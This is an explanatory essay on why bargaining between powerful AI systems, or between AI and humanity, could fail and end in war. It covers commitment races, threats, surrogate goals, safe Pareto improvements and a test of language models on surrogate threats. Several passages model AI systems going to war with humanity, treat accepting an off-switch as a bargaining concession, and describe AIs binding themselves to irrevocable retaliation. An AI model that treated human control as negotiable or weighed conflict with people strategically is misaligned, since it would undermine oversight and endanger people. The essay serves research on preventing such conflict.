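Deals can fail because each side knows things about itself that the other does not. Suppose war destroys a fifth of the resources, and A can't tell whether B is strong, with a 50% chance of winning, or weak, with a 20% chance. A strong B will fight unless it gets 0.4 of the resources, while a weak B will settle for 0.16. If A demands 0.6 for itself, B agrees either way. If A demands 0.84, a weak B agrees but a strong B fights, which leaves A with an average of 0.4. The larger demand gives A more on average if B is more than 45% likely to be weak, so A can rationally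 risk a war that both would regret. If war destroyed 90% of the resources, A would have to be 97% sure that B was weak to take that risk. B could announce that it was strong, but that wouldn't settle the question because a weak B would say the same.

Deals also fail when one side can't trust the other to keep them. Suppose humanity would have a 90% chance of defeating a group of AI systems now but only a 10% chance later. There are resources worth 1 to divide in each period. A war now would destroy a fifth of the resources in both periods, and the winner would keep the rest. That war is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2, or 1.44, to humanity. If humanity waits, it can get at most 1 now and 0.28 later, or 1.28 in total, because the AIs will by then go to war if they are offered less than 0.72. Humanity therefore attacks, even if the AIs offer it everything today. If the AIs could bind themselves to leave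 humanity 0.75 in each period, humanity would get 1.5 in total and the AIs would get 0.5, instead of the 0.16 they could expect from a war now.

Goldstein argues that both problems would be unusually severe between AI and humanity. Benchmark scores don't translate into odds of winning a war, there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from, and many people may refuse to believe that an AI could be a serious opponent. AI abilities can also improve suddenly, which leaves little time to renegotiate. Some of the things the two sides would most likely negotiate over would also shift power between them. For instance, accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI in every later dispute, while winning the right to improve itself would strengthen it.

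Goldstein adds that a war between AI and humanity might be hard to limit. Schelling thought that enemies restrain themselves at conspicuous lines, such as a coast or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons, partly because each side has something similar to protect. AI systems may have no cities or civilians that humans could spare in return, and their data centers may stand inside human cities. One of his suggestions adapts the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal that rivals publish price lists for destruction. Such a list might match each human city with a particular computing cluster.

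This argument is about AI systems roughly as powerful as people, since a much stronger AI would lose little by fighting. It also depends heavily on how machines differ from people. Two AI systems might understand each other far better than either understands people, and they might be able to make their agreements binding.

### What binding agreements could fix

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, suggests that AGIs could copy themselves and let their rivals inspect the copies. Two AGIs could also build a successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty, which would solve the problem of the shifting balance of power. The successor could also use a lottery to settle a dispute over something indivisible, such as a holy site. Without a binding agreement, the loser could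 fight instead of accepting the result.

Binding commitments would also make deterrence simpler. An attacker who could read the code that commits its target to retaliate would not strike, and nobody would have to deliberately raise the risk of catastrophe to make the threat believable.

But advanced AIs might not get this far. Early AGIs might be able to start a destructive war before they could inspect one another or design trustworthy successors. If building a transparent successor took a long time, a system that stopped to build one might fall behind its rivals. Some limits may also be permanent. A huge civilization's willingness to fight might depend on so many details that only a computationally demanding simulation could reveal it, and its rival might be unable to check that the details were true.

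Partial progress could even make things worse. Clifton expects that more credible commitments might encourage parties to make more threats. They would also remove the chance to back down, so more threats could be carried out even if targets defied them less often. Suppose targets defy an ordinary threat on 2% of occasions, and the threatener then carries it out one time in ten, which makes two executed threats per thousand occasions. If the threatener has visibly bound itself, targets might defy the threat on only 0.5% of occasions, but the threatener would carry it out every time they did, which makes five per thousand.

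Russia was still free to back down when NATO countries ignored its warnings about arming Ukraine. If a machine had controlled Russia's response, NATO might have sent no tanks, or the war might have become nuclear. Avoiding nuclear war in the near-misses also depended on people who could still decide to wait.

Some agents might not want a deal because they dislike the other side's gains. In the even contest with a fifth of the resources destroyed, acceptable deals gave A between 0.4 and 0.6. If each side minded the other's gains half as much as it valued its own, the range would shrink to between 0.47 and 0.53. If each minded them equally, only an equal split would remain. Clifton thinks an agent is unlikely to be so spiteful that it loses nothing by fighting, but worries that training could produce milder spite, for example by rewarding AIs for doing better than their opponents instead of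 for doing well.

### Two players who commit blindly

Clifton lists incompatible commitments as a cause of conflict. Fearon left this cause out because he assumed that the parties would coordinate on a good deal if one existed. The standard illustration is Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and whoever swerves loses face. If both commit to going straight, they crash.

| | B swerves | B drives on |
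|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A drives on | 1, −1 | −100, −100 |

If A visibly throws out its steering wheel, B does best to swerve, since losing 1 is better than losing 100. Committing first is therefore worth 2 more than committing second, so both drivers want to commit quickly.

Now suppose that each driver must decide whether to throw out the wheel before seeing what the other has done. If *q* is the chance that the other driver commits, committing is worth (1 − *q*) − 100*q* and swerving is worth −*q*, so committing is better when *q* is below 1%. If both drivers commit exactly 1% of the time and each has correct beliefs about the other, neither can do better, and they crash once in 10,000 games on average. But if each is too confident that the other is cautious, and believes the other has only a 0.5% chance of committing, both correctly calculate that committing is better,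 and they are certain to crash.

A worse crash doesn't necessarily discourage commitment. If crashing meant a loss of 10,000, each driver would commit only if *q* was below 0.01%. But each might also be more confident that nobody else would dare risk such a crash, which makes committing attractive.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that AGIs could rush to make commitments before thinking them through. In his argument, agents that choose only by expected consequences threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and they give in to whoever has already made a credible threat. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to. The race depends on the order in which agents learn about one another, so even civilizations that have never met can be in one. Thinking longer would help agents choose better commitments,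 but each fears that while it thinks, it will discover a commitment it has to yield to.

In his main example, two AGIs think briefly about game theory and bind themselves to punish bullies. They define bullying differently because they have adopted different theories of fair bargaining. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

Even honest parties could make incompatible commitments. Suppose two civilizations have to divide 100 star systems. A benefits equally from every system, but B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, gives 50 to each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Here that fraction is two-thirds, so A gets about 67 systems and B about 33. If A has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, they demand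 about 117 systems between them, and each is sure that the other's demand is unfair.

### Refusing to give in

The simplest defense against extortion is to commit never to give in. An extortionist who knows this has nothing to gain from a threat, so she doesn't make one. This works only if she learns of the policy before she commits to carrying out her threat. If she learns of it afterward, she will carry out the threat when she is refused. She could also commit in advance to punishing anyone who adopts such a policy, which would put both sides back in a game of Chicken.

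Disagreement about what counts as a threat causes a different problem. In the star example, the civilizations would still fight even if both sincerely promised never to yield to extortion and to accept any fair offer. Holding to this policy more firmly would make war more certain.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has proposed a softer version, which Clifton mentions among promising ideas. A party sometimes accepts an unfair demand, but rarely enough that it removes the incentive to make one. If B thinks 50 systems is a fair share for A, and A demands 67, B accepts slightly less than 75% of the time. Assuming A gets nothing when B refuses, it gets slightly less than 50 on average, so it gains nothing by asking for more. The two sides then fail to agree about a quarter of the time instead of always. That is far better than certain war, but it would still be terrible if each failure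 destroyed everything in dispute.

The online essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) first argued that a superintelligence could escape a commitment race by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. It then identified what it called a potentially fatal flaw and retreated to the weaker claim that a good policy could keep a small clash between demands from escalating into disaster. That claim seems much easier to defend because it doesn't require either side to guess the other's demands correctly.

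### Disclosing secrets on conditions

If hidden strength causes wars, the two sides could try to reveal it, and a strong side sometimes has good reason to. In the earlier example, a strong B that proved its strength would face a demand of 0.6 instead of 0.84. When sides that can prove their strength do so, their opponents assume that any side offering no proof is weaker. The strongest of the remaining sides then want to prove their strength too, and this repeats until opponents take silence as a sign of weakness.

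This fails when the proof would also expose a weakness. Governments have this problem with missile submarines, because revealing the submarines' locations to an enemy would prove that they exist but also make them easy to destroy.

Conditional disclosure is an attempt to solve this. In Clifton's example, a country's secrets include its chance of winning a war and the design of a new weapon. It agrees to reveal them only if its rival first binds itself not to exploit what it learns about the weapon. The two then avoid the destruction of war by holding a lottery in which each side's chance of winning equals its chance of winning the war. AIs might make such disclosures by letting copies of themselves inspect each other in isolation and send back only the information needed for a deal.

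DiGiovanni and Clifton showed in 2022 that agents able to make conditional disclosures and commitments always have an efficient outcome available that is stable once they reach it. An outcome is efficient if no change to it would benefit everyone, which rules out wasteful war. The result is encouraging, but it requires that the disclosures be feasible and verifiable, and it doesn't ensure that the parties will choose the efficient outcome. Two agents that know everything about each other's strength can still bind themselves to incompatible demands.

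### Surrogate goals

Other proposals accept that threats may fail and try to make the failures harmless. Caspar Oesterheld suggested one of them in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* developed it further. An agent that fears threats adopts an additional, otherwise meaningless goal. In Baumann's example, the agent comes to care intensely that nobody makes a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across. Extortionists can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill someone, so a threat that goes wrong results in a sphere rather than a death.

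In an example from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob therefore has his AI agent, which makes such decisions for him, care just as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements.

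Suppose that leaving the market would transfer $1,000 from Bob to Alice, that the advertisements would cost Bob $5,000, and that his agent gives in 80% of the time.

| | Alice threatens advertisements | Alice threatens to burn $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gives in (80%) | Bob loses $1,000, Alice gains $1,000 | Bob loses $1,000, Alice gains $1,000 |
| Agent refuses (20%) | Bob loses $5,000, Alice loses $100 | Bob loses nothing, Alice loses $100 |
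| Average | Bob loses $1,800, Alice gains $780 | Bob loses $800, Alice gains $780 |

Bob saves an average of $1,000 and Alice does exactly as well as before, so she has no reason to object, but also no reason to switch. Bob can give her a reason to switch by having his agent give in to the burning threat 81% of the time. Alice then makes $791 from the threat on average, and Bob loses only $810.

On a larger scale, the benefit could be enormous. In the worst case of MacAskill's calculation, executed threats that used 1% of all resources canceled out the value of the future. If that 1% went to burning money or making platinum spheres instead, the future would keep 99% of its value. Surrender would still cause losses, since Bob's agent still leaves the market 80% of the time.

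The idea depends on several conditions that may be hard to meet.

Alice has to believe that the agent really cares about the surrogate. If she suspects a trick, she will threaten the advertisements as before, which leaves Bob no worse off than without the surrogate goal. Once the agent has the surrogate goal, it has a reason to hide it, so Baumann thinks it is easier to announce the change beforehand or to build the goal in from the start. The agent must also be unable to change its goals again. Otherwise it might drop the surrogate or protect it with another one.

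The surrogate should be neither easier nor harder to threaten than the original. If burning money were legal and the advertisements were not, Alice might threaten Bob more often. On the figures above, he would be worse off if threats became more than 2.25 times as frequent. If the surrogate were less useful to her than the original, she might punish him for adopting it by targeting something he really cared about. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* adds that the two sides may not know exactly how attractive each kind of threat is.

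Alice might also make both threats at once to increase the pressure. Baumann therefore prefers a surrogate that can grow without limit, so that Alice can threaten to make a bigger sphere instead of adding a threat of murder. Surrogate goals may also work less well in groups. A threat to kill one person frightens the whole family, but if every relative has a different surrogate goal, a threat to make one sphere frightens only one of them, so the extortionist may prefer the original threat.

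Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether a language model can respond to a surrogate threat, in this case a threat to burn money, as it would to a real one. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly surrogate, and ran them on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all now several generations old. Telling the models to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Further training, which they tried only on GPT-3.5, worked much better. So did having the model detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat it replaced, and answer the translation in a fresh conversation. Because the conversation is new, the model answers without any indication that refusing would cause no real harm.

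The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 situations where money might burn for other reasons, it changed the models' choices by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the trained model.

No scenario contained a live extortionist, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would switch to the harmless threat. The models' ordinary behavior was also an unreliable baseline. Some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, while even strong models often gave in to absurd ones, such as a threat to spend money on pineapple pizzas, until the researchers changed the instructions.

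### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a concept Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a safe one as a change to how agents bargain that benefits all of them whatever strategies they started with. The parties don't need to agree on what is fair, which the two civilizations in the star example couldn't do.

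Another kind of commitment replaces a war with a simulation of it. Suppose two AIs have each locked in a demand for 60% of some resource without knowing what the other has done. They fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the war destroys 80% of the resource, so each gets 10% on average. If they had agreed beforehand to honor the result of a simulated war, each would get 50% on average. Armies have similarly let two champions fight in place of a battle, though the losing army could always fight anyway. AIs would need a commitment strong enough to prevent the loser from doing this.

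However, an AI that expects only a simulated war has less to lose from conflict, so it may demand 90% instead of 60%. Its rival will foresee this and may refuse to take part. DiGiovanni proposes that each AI show that it makes the same demands whether or not the other joins the scheme. This may not be enough, because an AI that demands 60% in both cases might have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the other would stay out. Researchers disagree about whether this second kind of inflation matters.

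*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives conditions under which every agent has its own reason to take part, provided the agents submit programs that can read one another. The paper's scheme leaves no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. In the example with two demands for 60%, each AI would get at least 40%, instead of the 10% it could expect from a war.

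DiGiovanni's agenda lists the assumptions behind this strong guarantee. The agents must choose their programs independently, and each must be able to verify what the other would have done in different circumstances. Each must also expect that others won't bargain harder just because it offered a way out. The agents might insist on different improvements, which would bring back the bargaining problem the improvements were meant to avoid.

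Finding a safe improvement can also be difficult. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study commitments that others can check only after the fact. They give efficient methods for deciding whether a safe improvement exists in some kinds of game, but prove that the problem is computationally hard in others.

### Would capable agents still carry out threats?

On the optimistic view, capable agents would almost never carry out a threat, because they would foresee the disaster and bargain to avoid it. A superintelligence could presumably improve on any solution that human researchers can think of, such as a simulated war. Even DiGiovanni, who works on preventing failures, expects AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default. People also rarely carry out serious threats against one another, which gives the view some support.

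Kokotajlo gives several answers to the comparison with people. An AGI could bind itself to lifelong revenge by editing its code, which people cannot do. Some AGIs may be harder to retaliate against than any person. People do carry out terrible threats in places without a working government, and civilizations that have never met may be in a similar position. He thinks the stakes justify much more thought, though he is not certain that commitment races are a serious problem.

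The optimists have the better argument about agents that have studied each other and are still free to choose. Such agents have strong reasons to find a deal and several ways to do so. But intelligence doesn't help an agent that has already bound itself to a bad policy, or whose designers have bound it to one. DiGiovanni describes developers who take the seemingly prudent step of forbidding their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, even if it understood why it should.

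In February 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk held a workshop on what AI companies could do to keep such options open. Participants wanted clearer concepts and tests for obviously bad behavior in current models. DiGiovanni reported in an April agenda that the models of the time were mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas, even when given a lot of background material. Models have improved quickly since then, so this is weak evidence about what later systems will understand, but early systems could still make commitments that constrain later ones.

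Two nuclear states face some risk every year, but if incompatible commitments were the only problem, two civilizations would face most of their risk once, when each discovered what the other had committed to. A hundred civilizations form 4,950 pairs. If each pair had a 0.1% chance of a clash, one would expect about five clashes in total, however long the civilizations lasted. But a clash between binding commitments might never end, because neither side could call it off.

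An AI system that bound itself to punish an attack would run a lasting risk of doing so in error. It would still have to recognize an attack, and a faulty sensor or a forged message could trigger the punishment centuries after both sides had made peace. The commitment could allow for a delay or a second check, but an enemy could exploit any such exception.
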